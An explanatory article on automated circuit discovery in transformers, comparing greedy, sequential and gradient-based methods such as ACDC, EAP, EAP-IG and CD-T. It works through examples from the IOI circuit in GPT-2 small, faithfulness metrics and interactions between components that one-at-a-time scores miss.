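# Greedy, beam and global search for circuits in neural networks

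## Circuits, patching and the choice of a subset

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that accounts for one of its behaviours. In a language model, that behaviour might be finishing a sentence, adding two numbers or answering a multiple-choice question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, find a circuit by choosing a subset of the network's hundreds, thousands or millions of parts. There are too many subsets to try them all, so every practical method takes a shortcut. Most methods are greedy: they score parts one at a time, or work back from the output, and keep whatever looks best at each step. Others build several partial circuits in parallel or evaluate whole subsets at once.

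### The network as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their output to the current vector at each position, so that vector is a running sum, known as the residual stream. This way of analysing transformers goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

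Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the sum out. If $y_0$ is the embedded input and $y_i$ the output of component $i$, then

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j \text{ upstream of } i} y_j\Big).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the sum into one number, called a logit, for each word in its vocabulary. A word with a higher logit is more probable as the next word.

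The equation shows that a component receives the output of every earlier component directly, including those many layers below. In the computation graph, each component is a node, and an edge runs from $j$ to $i$ wherever $y_j$ enters the input of $i$. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) gave each head separate nodes for its different inputs. This produced about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small, the field's standard test model, which has 117 million parameters. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges for CodeLlama-13B.

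A circuit can be a set of nodes, each kept with all its outgoing connections, or a set of edges, each carrying one node's output to one other node. The same distinction applies to measurement. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) explains that changing a node's output everywhere reveals its total effect on a later node, while changing only what it passes along one edge isolates the direct effect.

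A path is a connected chain of edges, and a complete path runs from the input embedding to the output logits. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. At each layer a path can pass through one head or skip the layer, so there are $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, complete paths through the heads alone. Choosing edges gives only limited control over which paths are kept. For example, keeping the four edges in A→B→D and C→B→E also keeps the paths A→B→E and C→B→D.

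### Patching one pair of prompts

Patching is the main way to find out what a component does. It replaces the component's activation with the one it takes on another input and measures how the output changes. The usual example is indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt keeps the sentence but uses three unrelated names, for instance "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing in the text favours one answer.

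The measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small has an average difference of 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and it gives the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to probability for two reasons. First, a component that promotes names in general raises both logits, so its effect cancels out. Second, because components add to the residual stream, each one's contribution to the logit difference is roughly the same regardless of the others, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They also warn that a patch that merely damages the model can produce a false positive by lowering the logit of the wrong answer, which increases the difference.

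Take head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). Noising it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of head 9.9.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt, but put the stored output in place of the head's own, and let all later layers compute as usual.
3. Subtract the resulting logit difference from that of an ordinary clean run.

Denoising swaps the roles. The clean activation goes into a corrupted run, and the measurement is how much of the preference for "Mary" comes back. Write $a$ for the clean prompt, $a'$ for the corrupted one, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the logit difference on $a$ when component $M$ takes its activation from $a'$. The noising effect (NIE) and the denoising effect (PIE) are then

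$$\text{NIE}(M) = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE}(M) = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

The abbreviations stand for "natural" and "pure" indirect effect, terms from causal inference. Noising tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two effects can differ greatly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 1,000 prompt pairs, head 9.9 had a denoising effect of +2.575, the largest of any head, but a noising effect of only +0.294. The head contributes much less when the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt.

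Researchers can patch an edge in the same way, by changing only what one component receives from another. *Observable Propagation* (2023) describes how to extend this to a whole path. The corrupted output of the first component enters only the input of the second, and so on along the path to the output.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues traced the task back from the logits, at each stage patching the direct routes into the heads they had already found. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups, which together identify the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Three duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. Four induction heads, which depend on two previous token heads, supply the same information by another route. Four S-inhibition heads carry the result to the end of the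 sentence, where it shifts the attention of the three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) from "John" to "Mary", which they copy to the output. Two negative name movers (10.7 and 11.10) lower the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues found the remaining eight heads, the backup name movers, only after knocking out the regular ones. With every head outside the circuit held at its average activation over three-name prompts, the logit difference stays within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance. The researchers left the MLP layers intact throughout, so the circuit consists only of heads.

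This hand-made circuit has become the usual reference for automated methods, but it is a reference for only one kind of corruption, because patching finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), recommend symmetric token replacement, which here would mean exchanging the names so that the prompt stays a valid IOI sentence with the other answer. Both prompts then contain a repeated name, so patching heads that only detect repetition has less effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that ranking heads by noising effect under this corruption would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including one that ranks second with the three-name prompts.

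### Circuit discovery as an optimisation

There are two ways to state the problem. One fixes a standard and looks for the smallest subset $C$ of the graph $G$ that meets it:

$$\min_{C \subseteq G} |C| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(C) \ge \tau,$$

where $f$ is faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour remains when everything outside $C$ is patched, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat faithfulness as a pass-or-fail test of any kind and call a solution cardinally minimal. The other way, which Bhaskar and colleagues use, fixes a size budget $B$ and looks for the most faithful subset within it:

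$$\min_{C \subseteq G} \; \mathbb{E}\big[D(p_G \,\|\, p_C)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |C| \le B.$$

Here $p_G$ and $p_C$ are the next-word probabilities of the full model and the circuit, and $D$ measures the gap between them, usually as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

Either problem would be easy with few components, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$. A computer that tested a billion per second would need about $7 \times 10^{26}$ years to test them all. Even if we knew that the circuit had exactly 26 heads, about $3 \times 10^{28}$ candidates would remain. For a set of 32,000 edges, the number of subsets has more than 9,600 digits.

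Most methods therefore score all the components first, then use the scores to select a subset. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), Arad, Belinkov and colleagues describe this two-stage pipeline as typical. Exact patching is the straightforward way to score, but it needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Attribution scores estimate the same effect, usually from gradients, and need only a handful of runs to cover all edges. Selection can be as simple as taking the top $n$. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna and colleagues select $n$ edges greedily and then delete any node left with no inputs or no outputs, since a node whose inputs are all corrupted might as well be absent. Nikankin and colleagues note in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) that selection has been studied much less than scoring. Some methods do not separate the two stages. For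 example, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues tests an edge and decides whether to keep it in the same step.

Greedy search makes the best single choice at each step and never revises it. Beam search keeps the best $W$ partial solutions at each step, so it is the same as greedy search when $W = 1$. Global search evaluates whole subsets, by exact optimisation, enumeration, sampling or learning a mask over all components at once. All three often maximise a surrogate objective, such as the sum of the chosen edges' attribution scores, because measuring the faithfulness of each candidate would take too long.

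### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as a ratio:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full network and $\varnothing$ the network with every component patched. If the full model scores 3.5, the empty circuit 0.5 and a candidate 2.9, the candidate's faithfulness is 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. Nothing caps the ratio at 1. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers can beat the model it came from.

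A single number at a single size makes methods hard to compare, since one may do well with 1% of the edges and another with 10%. Mueller and colleagues therefore take the whole curve of faithfulness against the share $k$ of edges kept, and summarise it twice:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Both areas are estimated from measurements at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, joined by straight lines (the trapezoidal rule). A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, so circuits built from whole nodes use up their edge budget quickly.

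Two invented methods, measured at five sizes, show how the summaries can disagree:

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Method A picks helpful components and overshoots the model's real behaviour, which improves its CPR score. Method B stays closer to that behaviour and scores better on CMD. Mueller and colleagues consider both metrics legitimate, CPR for finding whatever promotes a behaviour and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt performance. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components, because including those components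 in the circuit lowers faithfulness. This happens in small circuits if the harmful components enter before the helpful ones they offset. Leaving them out also worsens the CMD score, because faithfulness then rises above 1 and CMD counts the excess.

### Three sources of error

When an automated method returns a poor circuit, the problem may be the scores, the search or the metric, and each has a different remedy.

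Scores can misstate what a component does. Gradient estimates are approximate, and exact patching still tests each edge alone, which Mueller and colleagues note may poorly predict the effect of removing many edges at once. Exact scores can also differ depending on the type of patching. Head 9.9 ranks first among the 144 heads by denoising effect and twelfth by noising effect, and more precision would not settle which rank to use.

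Even with fixed scores, a search can miss the subset with the highest total score. If a high-scoring edge connects to the output only through an edge with a score near zero, a greedy search that passes over the weak edge never reaches the strong one. Nikankin and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing greedy selection with integer linear programming, an exact optimisation technique. In early experiments, the exact solver reached much higher total scores, but faithfulness hardly improved. They suspect that the scores are the problem. Scores that are accurate individually but not additive would produce the same result.

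Metric errors are harder to notice, because the wrong subset scores well. Wang and colleagues built a naive version of the IOI circuit without the negative and backup name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the complete circuit, so a search guided by that gap alone would have ranked it higher. But when they knocked out the same heads in both the naive circuit and the model, the model's performance held up far better, which showed that the circuit was missing parts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores also shift with seemingly minor changes in how the experimenter patches the rest of the network. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested the same edge circuits in two ways on a copying task. Keeping every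 outgoing edge of any node with a selected edge, rather than only the selected edges, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also extracted 75 circuits for that task from five models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. Within a model, the circuits differed in structure but were largely interchangeable in function. A search that returns a different subset from the reference circuit is therefore not necessarily wrong.

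## How greedy circuit search works

Greedy methods differ mainly in when they measure each component's importance. Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), by Conmy and colleagues, tests each edge in a network that lacks the edges it has already removed. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge once in the intact network, then selects which to keep. Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T) works in rounds, first finding attention heads that affect the output and then finding heads that feed into those.

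### Testing edges one after another

ACDC starts from the whole network and deletes. It needs clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every activation.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, go through the incoming edges one by one. Replace what the edge carries with its stored corrupted value, leave all earlier deletions in force, and run the model on the clean prompts.
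4. If the KL divergence from the full model's predictions has risen by less than $\tau$, make the deletion permanent. Otherwise restore the edge and keep it.

With $G$ for the full model and $H$ for the current circuit, the test for deleting edge $e$ is

$$D(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D(G \,\|\, H) < \tau.$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and the current divergence is 0.30. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.33, ACDC removes it. ACDC then compares the divergence from removing the next edge with 0.33, and keeps that edge if the divergence would rise to 0.40.

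Because ACDC works backwards from the output, it reaches a node's outgoing edges before its incoming ones. If it deletes all the outgoing edges, nothing the node receives can reach the output, so it deletes the incoming edges too. ACDC may also keep an edge near the output and later delete every input to the node that edge comes from. The edge then carries only corrupted activations, so removing it changes nothing, but this requires a separate clean-up step. Conmy and colleagues removed such edges from their IOI circuit.

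### Threshold and order

The threshold limits the damage from each deletion, and the total can grow far beyond it. In Pythia-410M, one of the five open models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, ACDC with a threshold of 0.00025 deleted about 77,000 of 80,581 edges. The resulting circuit had a divergence of 0.29, more than a thousand times the threshold. (Their paper writes the test as a limit on the total divergence, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. A limit on each increase fits it.)

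Small changes in $\tau$ can change the circuit a great deal. On the IOI task, Conmy and colleagues found nine heads at $\tau = 0.0575$, all in the manual circuit but none of them negative name movers. At $\tau = 0.00398$, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges, and the circuit included the negative name movers as well as heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that the manual analysis had not reported. In a four-layer model that completes Python docstrings, $\tau = 0.005$ left 258 of 1,377 edges with a divergence of 0.33, while $\tau = 0.095$ left 34 edges with a divergence of 1.2.

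The algorithm has no rule for choosing among these circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried eleven thresholds per model, discarded any threshold if another gave a circuit both smaller and more faithful, and chose from the rest. Moving to a neighbouring threshold still changed circuit size by a factor of two to three.

The order of the tests also affects the results. By default, Conmy and colleagues visited a node's inputs from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones within a layer. On an induction task, where a two-layer model continues a sequence it has seen before, they got better results by visiting lower-numbered heads first. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so there was no reason to expect this.

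Redundancy is one way for order to matter. Take two inputs $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, and the output

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This is an OR gate: the output is 1 if either input is 1. When both are 1, deleting either leaves the output unchanged, but the remaining input is then essential. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with this structure, and ACDC deleted the input it visited first and kept the other.

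The choice of metric can make the order in which edges are tested matter more. In a single run of an early version of ACDC on IOI, with logit difference in place of KL divergence, the circuit's logit difference swung between 1.5 and 5.0. If the aim is to match the full model, an edge that raises the logit difference looks dispensable while the circuit is above the model's value and important while it is below. Whether the edge is kept then depends on when the search tests it.

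### Scoring every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced ACDC's thousands of test runs with a linear estimate. Let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and let the loss $L$ be minus the task metric. The EAP score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L,$$

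where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt. The score multiplies the change in what the edge carries by the slope of the loss. A positive score predicts that corrupting the edge would raise the loss, which means the edge helps with the task.

The method takes little compute because edges share these terms. All edges leaving $u$ have the same $z'_u - z_u$, and all edges entering $v$ have the same gradient. A forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to compute all the terms, which then only need to be multiplied.

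The estimate can be poor. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that a linear fit on EAP scores explained only 27% of the variation in exact patching scores ($R^2 = 0.27$). For the outlying edges they examined, the effect levelled off as the activation moved towards its corrupted value, so the initial slope overstated the full effect. EAP also fails completely with KL divergence as the metric. On the clean prompt, the unpatched model's divergence from itself is zero, its minimum, so every gradient is zero too.

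In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues address flat slopes with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. If $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the EAP-IG score is

$$s_{\mathrm{IG}}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

With $m = 1$ this is ordinary EAP. To see what the extra points add, suppose a model's output is $\min(x, 1)$ and $x$ falls from 2 on the clean prompt to 0 on the corrupted one, so the output drops by 1. The slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so EAP predicts no change. EAP-IG with five steps takes slopes at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. These slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.4, so the predicted change is $-2 \times 0.4 = -0.8$.

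Integrated gradients usually takes 20 to 300 steps, but Hanna and colleagues found that using more than two steps made little difference to faithfulness, and they settled on five. The blended inputs also make KL divergence usable, because its gradient is zero at the original input but not at the blended ones.

It is less clear why EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's on several of the six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer than EAP's to the exact patching scores, and its ranking of all edges was further from the exact ranking. But its scores correlated better with the exact scores, and its ranking agreed more with the exact one on the top 50 or so edges. A small circuit uses only the top of the ranking, so errors further down do little harm.

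### From scores to a circuit

Syed and colleagues sort the edges by the magnitude of their scores and keep the top $k$. This does not ensure that the edges connect. Hanna and colleagues instead grow the circuit from the logits:

1. Start with the logits as the only node.
2. List every unused edge that leads into a node already in the circuit.
3. Add the listed edge with the largest absolute score, together with the node it comes from.
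4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has $n$ edges.

The greedy rule is arguably closer to Prim's algorithm for spanning trees than to Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, to which it has been compared. Like Prim's, it compares single edges rather than the lengths of whole paths. Every node it adds has a path to the logits, but some may have no path from the input, and pruning then removes them.

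Greedy search can go wrong on a graph with only four edges. The input $I$ feeds two components, $A$ and $B$, and both feed the logits $L$. The scores are 5 for A→L, 1 for B→L, 2 for I→A and 9 for I→B, and the budget is two edges.

A search that grows the circuit from the logits first chooses A→L over B→L. It can then add B→L, worth 1, or I→A, worth 2, so it adds I→A, for a total of 7. The best connected pair is B→L and I→B, worth 10, but I→B never becomes a candidate because the search did not add B→L, the weak edge that connects it to the logits.

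| Selection rule | Edges chosen | Total score | Connects input to logits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two edges | I→B, A→L | 14 | No |
| Growth from the logits | A→L, I→A | 7 | Yes |
| Growth from the input | I→B, I→A | 11 | No |
| Best connected pair | I→B, B→L | 10 | Yes |

Reversing the direction and growing from the input does not help here, because the search adds I→B, then I→A rather than B→L, and ends with two edges that never reach the logits. Growth from the logits also fails with a budget of three edges. It adds B→L, but $B$ still has no input, so pruning brings the total back to 7. The search adds I→B only with a fourth edge.

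If these four edges were the whole network, exact patching could not produce these scores. $B$ would get its only input from $I$ and send its only output to $L$, so corrupting either edge would send the same signal to the logits, and the two scores would be equal. Gradient estimates of the scores can still differ when $B$ is non-linear. In a real model, $B$ would also have many other connections, and a strong input whose effect spreads through many weak outgoing edges would produce the same pattern. In both cases, the growth rule misses the pair worth 10, a search error that an integer program could avoid.

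Hanna and colleagues found disconnected circuits on subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low. Circuits of 100 and 200 edges contained so many nodes without inputs that pruning left nothing. Both the growth rule and the top-$k$ rule failed this way because the scores were wrong. With EAP-IG scores, the same growth rule included the missing edge.

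### Working back in rounds

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) scores heads using contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), without patching or gradients. CD-T splits a head's output into its average over a set of reference prompts, $\gamma$, and its deviation from that average, $\beta$. It then carries both parts through the later layers. At each multiplication, only terms made entirely from $\beta$ stay in $\beta$, and everything else goes to $\gamma$.

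Attention, for example, multiplies a key by a query. If the key is 2 + 1 and the query is 3 + 1, with the $\beta$ part written first, the product is 12. CD-T assigns $2 \times 3 = 6$ to $\beta$ and the other 6 to $\gamma$, although 5 of the 6 assigned to $\gamma$ come from multiplying a $\beta$ part by a $\gamma$ part. A head's score therefore excludes any effect the head has only in combination with the rest of the model.

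The search runs as follows:

1. Make the model's output the target.
2. For every head upstream of the target, carry $\beta$ forward and compute the head's relevance to the target.
3. Add the most relevant heads to the circuit. The cut-off in the experiments ranged from the top 10% to the top 1%.
4. Try removing each head in the circuit, and drop it if the circuit performs better without it. Repeat until nothing changes.
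5. Stop if the circuit performs about as well as the full model, or no better than in the previous round. Otherwise make the newly chosen heads the target and go back to step 2.

At the output, relevance is usually the task metric applied to $\beta$. For a target set $T$ inside the network, the relevance of head $s$ is

$$R(s, T) = \sum_{t \in T} \frac{\|\beta_t\|_1}{\|\gamma_t\|_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries.

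In the first round on IOI, the method found all three name movers, both negative name movers and three of the backup name movers. With the name movers as the target, it found three of the four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9 and 8.10). With those S-inhibition heads as the target, it found three of the four induction heads, but picked 5.10 in place of 6.9. The demonstration was partly guided, because Hsu and colleagues used the earlier manual analysis to choose which targets and token positions to examine.

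A head that CD-T misses never becomes a target. Heads that act mainly through it can still enter the circuit, because relevance includes indirect effects, but only if they score highly on another target. The cut-off therefore works much like ACDC's threshold, and Hsu and colleagues report that it took some tuning.

### Signed scores and magnitudes

A selection rule can rank edges by signed score, which puts those that lower performance last, or by magnitude, which puts them early if their effect is large. For example, suppose three edges contribute +5, −4 and +1 to the logit difference, so the full model scores 2. If the circuit can have only two edges, ranking by signed score selects +5 and +1, for a score of 6 and a faithfulness of 3. Ranking by magnitude selects +5 and −4, for a score of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.5. Signed ranking therefore suits CPR, while ranking by magnitude suits CMD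 because its circuit scores closer to the full model in this example.

Hanna and colleagues select by magnitude because they want the circuit to include everything important that the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance. ACDC's treatment of negative components depends on its metric. When Conmy and colleagues used ACDC to maximise the logit difference, it found no negative name movers at any threshold, because deleting one counts as an improvement. KL divergence penalises changes to the predictions in either direction, but even with this metric ACDC found the negative heads only at very low thresholds.

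CD-T's relevance score inside the network has no sign, which Hsu and colleagues consider an advantage for finding negative heads. But step 4 can remove these heads, because the algorithm as written prunes any head whose removal improves task performance, and negative heads are the most likely to meet that criterion. The paper's text describes a milder version that prunes the heads with the smallest impact, and Hsu and colleagues sometimes skipped pruning altogether.

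### How the two kinds of search fail

EAP and EAP-IG score all the edges at once, while ACDC tests them in sequence. An OR gate with both inputs at 1 shows the difference. Removing either input alone has no effect and the gradient is zero, so exact patching and EAP both score the two edges at zero, and a one-shot search drops both. ACDC removes one edge and keeps the other. A one-shot search can therefore lose a redundant function entirely, while a sequential search preserves it but may report only one of the parts that perform it.

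EAP-IG can partly avoid the problem because its blended prompts change many activations together. If both inputs of the gate fall from 1 to 0 between the clean and corrupted prompts, EAP-IG with five steps gives each edge a score of magnitude 0.4.

Better single-edge scores do not remove the weakness. Hanna and colleagues ran the same growth rule on exact patching scores. On IOI, the resulting circuits soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, measured by logit difference, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off near 0.6. But on a task that asks for the category of a word, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with KL divergence produced more faithful circuits than the exact scores did.

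Sequential search can return different circuits from one run to the next. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times per condition on their copying task, each time with newly sampled words of similar frequency. The average overlap between two circuits from the same condition, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either, ranged from 0.39 in the largest model to 0.80 in the smallest. Some of this variation comes from the prompts and would affect one-shot scores too.

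The same June 2026 study has the most recent direct comparison. In the models above 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2–15%. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that keeping the top $k$ edges can leave them disconnected. But their comparison changes both the scoring and the selection rule, so we can't tell how much of the gap the growth rule would close. It also covers only one task, and EAP-IG does well on the broader MIB benchmark.

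### What each search costs

The table counts model runs for one batch of prompts. Choosing edges from finished scores takes no further runs.

| Method | Model runs | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge | About 33,000 forward |
| EAP | Two forward, one backward | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG, $m = 5$ | One forward on the corrupted prompt, then five forward and five backward | 6 forward, 5 backward |
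| CD-T | About one forward pass per candidate head per round, plus pruning tests | Up to 144 forward per round, plus pruning tests |

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues timed two of these methods on 200 IOI examples with one H100 GPU. ACDC took 18,783 seconds, more than five hours, and EAP took 21 seconds. Doubling the number of examples roughly doubled both times. At the same size, ACDC's circuit was more faithful than EAP's, but their own method, which learns a mask over all edges, did better than both.

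The gap in compute widens when researchers want circuits of several sizes, because one set of EAP scores can be reused for every size, while ACDC needs a new sweep for each threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues report about 736 GPU-hours for their full extraction pipeline, including the search for thresholds.

Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain. On the docstring task, the combination matched the circuit found by hand better than EAP alone did. If EAP cut GPT-2 small to 1,000 edges, ACDC would need about 1,000 runs instead of 33,000. But ACDC only deletes edges, so if EAP wrongly discards some, such as both inputs of an OR gate, ACDC cannot restore them.

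## Interactions that one-at-a-time scores miss

Cutting a model down to a circuit changes thousands of components at once. Scores measured one component at a time predict the combined effect if the individual effects add up. Any difference between the combined effect and that sum is an interaction. A search that relies on single scores misses interactions, so it can drop components the model needs, even when only two heads interact.

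### Three cases with two heads

Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the rest of the model turns these outputs into a logit difference. In the OR case, the logit difference is 1 if at least one head outputs 1. In the AND case, it is 1 only if both do. In the cancelling pair, it is A's output minus B's. Removing a head means patching in its corrupted output, 0.

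| | OR | AND | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference with both heads | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| With A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With B alone | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| With neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effects of A and B | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Denoising effects of A and B | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| Joint effect of removing both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The individual noising effects sum to 0 in the OR case and 2 in the AND case, but the joint effect is 1 in both. For the cancelling pair, the individual effects sum to 0, which equals the joint effect, so there is no interaction.

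Now take three searches that each try to match the full model's output to within 0.1. One-shot scoring keeps every head whose noising effect exceeds 0.1 in magnitude. Sequential removal tests A and then B, and deletes a head if this takes the output less than 0.1 further from the full model's. Growth from an empty circuit starts with both heads removed and restores whichever one brings the output closest to the full model's, until neither helps. (Unlike the growth rule of Hanna and colleagues, this search measures the output at each step.)

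| Search | OR | AND | Cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot scoring keeps | Neither | Both | Both |
| Sequential removal keeps | One | Both | Both |
| Growth from an empty circuit keeps | One | Neither | Neither |
| Smallest circuit that matches the output | One | Both | Neither |

No search gets all three right. One-shot scoring fails on OR, as in the earlier ReLU example. Growth fails on AND because restoring either head alone changes nothing, so the search stops before it tries the pair.

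Sequential removal fails on the cancelling pair even though the two heads' effects are additive. Deleting A moves the output from 0 to −1 and deleting B moves it from 0 to 1, so the search keeps both heads, although deleting both would leave the output at 0. The effects add up on the logit difference, but the search scores candidates by their distance from the full model, which is 1 after either single deletion and 0 after both. KL divergence behaves the same way. The pair also violates monotonicity, the assumption that enlarging a circuit never makes it less faithful.

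As with the negative name movers, keeping both heads is a mistake only if the goal is the smallest circuit with the right output, rather than a full account of what the model does on the task.

Testing pairs of heads would resolve all three cases. But 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and 32,000 edges form about 512 million. Pair tests also fail if three heads can each perform the same function alone, since removing any two leaves the third.

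### Logic gates in GPT-2 small

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Zhu and colleagues looked for such patterns in a real model. They define a gate as a receiver node with two or more sender nodes. In an AND gate, ablating any one sender nearly eliminates the receiver's effect on the output. In an OR gate, the effect survives as long as one sender remains. In an ADDER gate, ablating each sender removes part of the effect.

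Noising starts with every sender active and switches one off, which changes the output of AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates. Denoising starts with every sender inactive and switches one on, which changes the output of OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates. An edge that appears only in the circuit found by noising therefore belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears in both belongs to an ADDER gate.

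Search methods differ in how much of the difficult gate they recover. With noising, EAP again finds no edges of an OR gate, and ACDC finds one. Edge Pruning, the mask-learning method of Bhaskar and colleagues, also finds one, and which one it finds depends on the mask's initial values. With denoising, the same happens with AND gates. Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions in a one-layer transformer with two heads.

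They then sorted the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task and removed one or two edges into the same receiver. One set of results, in KL divergence, shows the receiver's remaining effect on the output:

| Gate | Both edges kept | One edge removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The single removals partly repeat the sorting rule, which already assigned edges to OR gates because removing them one at a time had little effect. The double removals are a stronger test, and they support the OR label, since removing one edge barely changes the gate's effect but removing both eliminates it.

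Chen and colleagues matched these edges to the known roles of the heads and found that OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates mostly combined edges from heads with different roles; for example, an induction head needed input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads.

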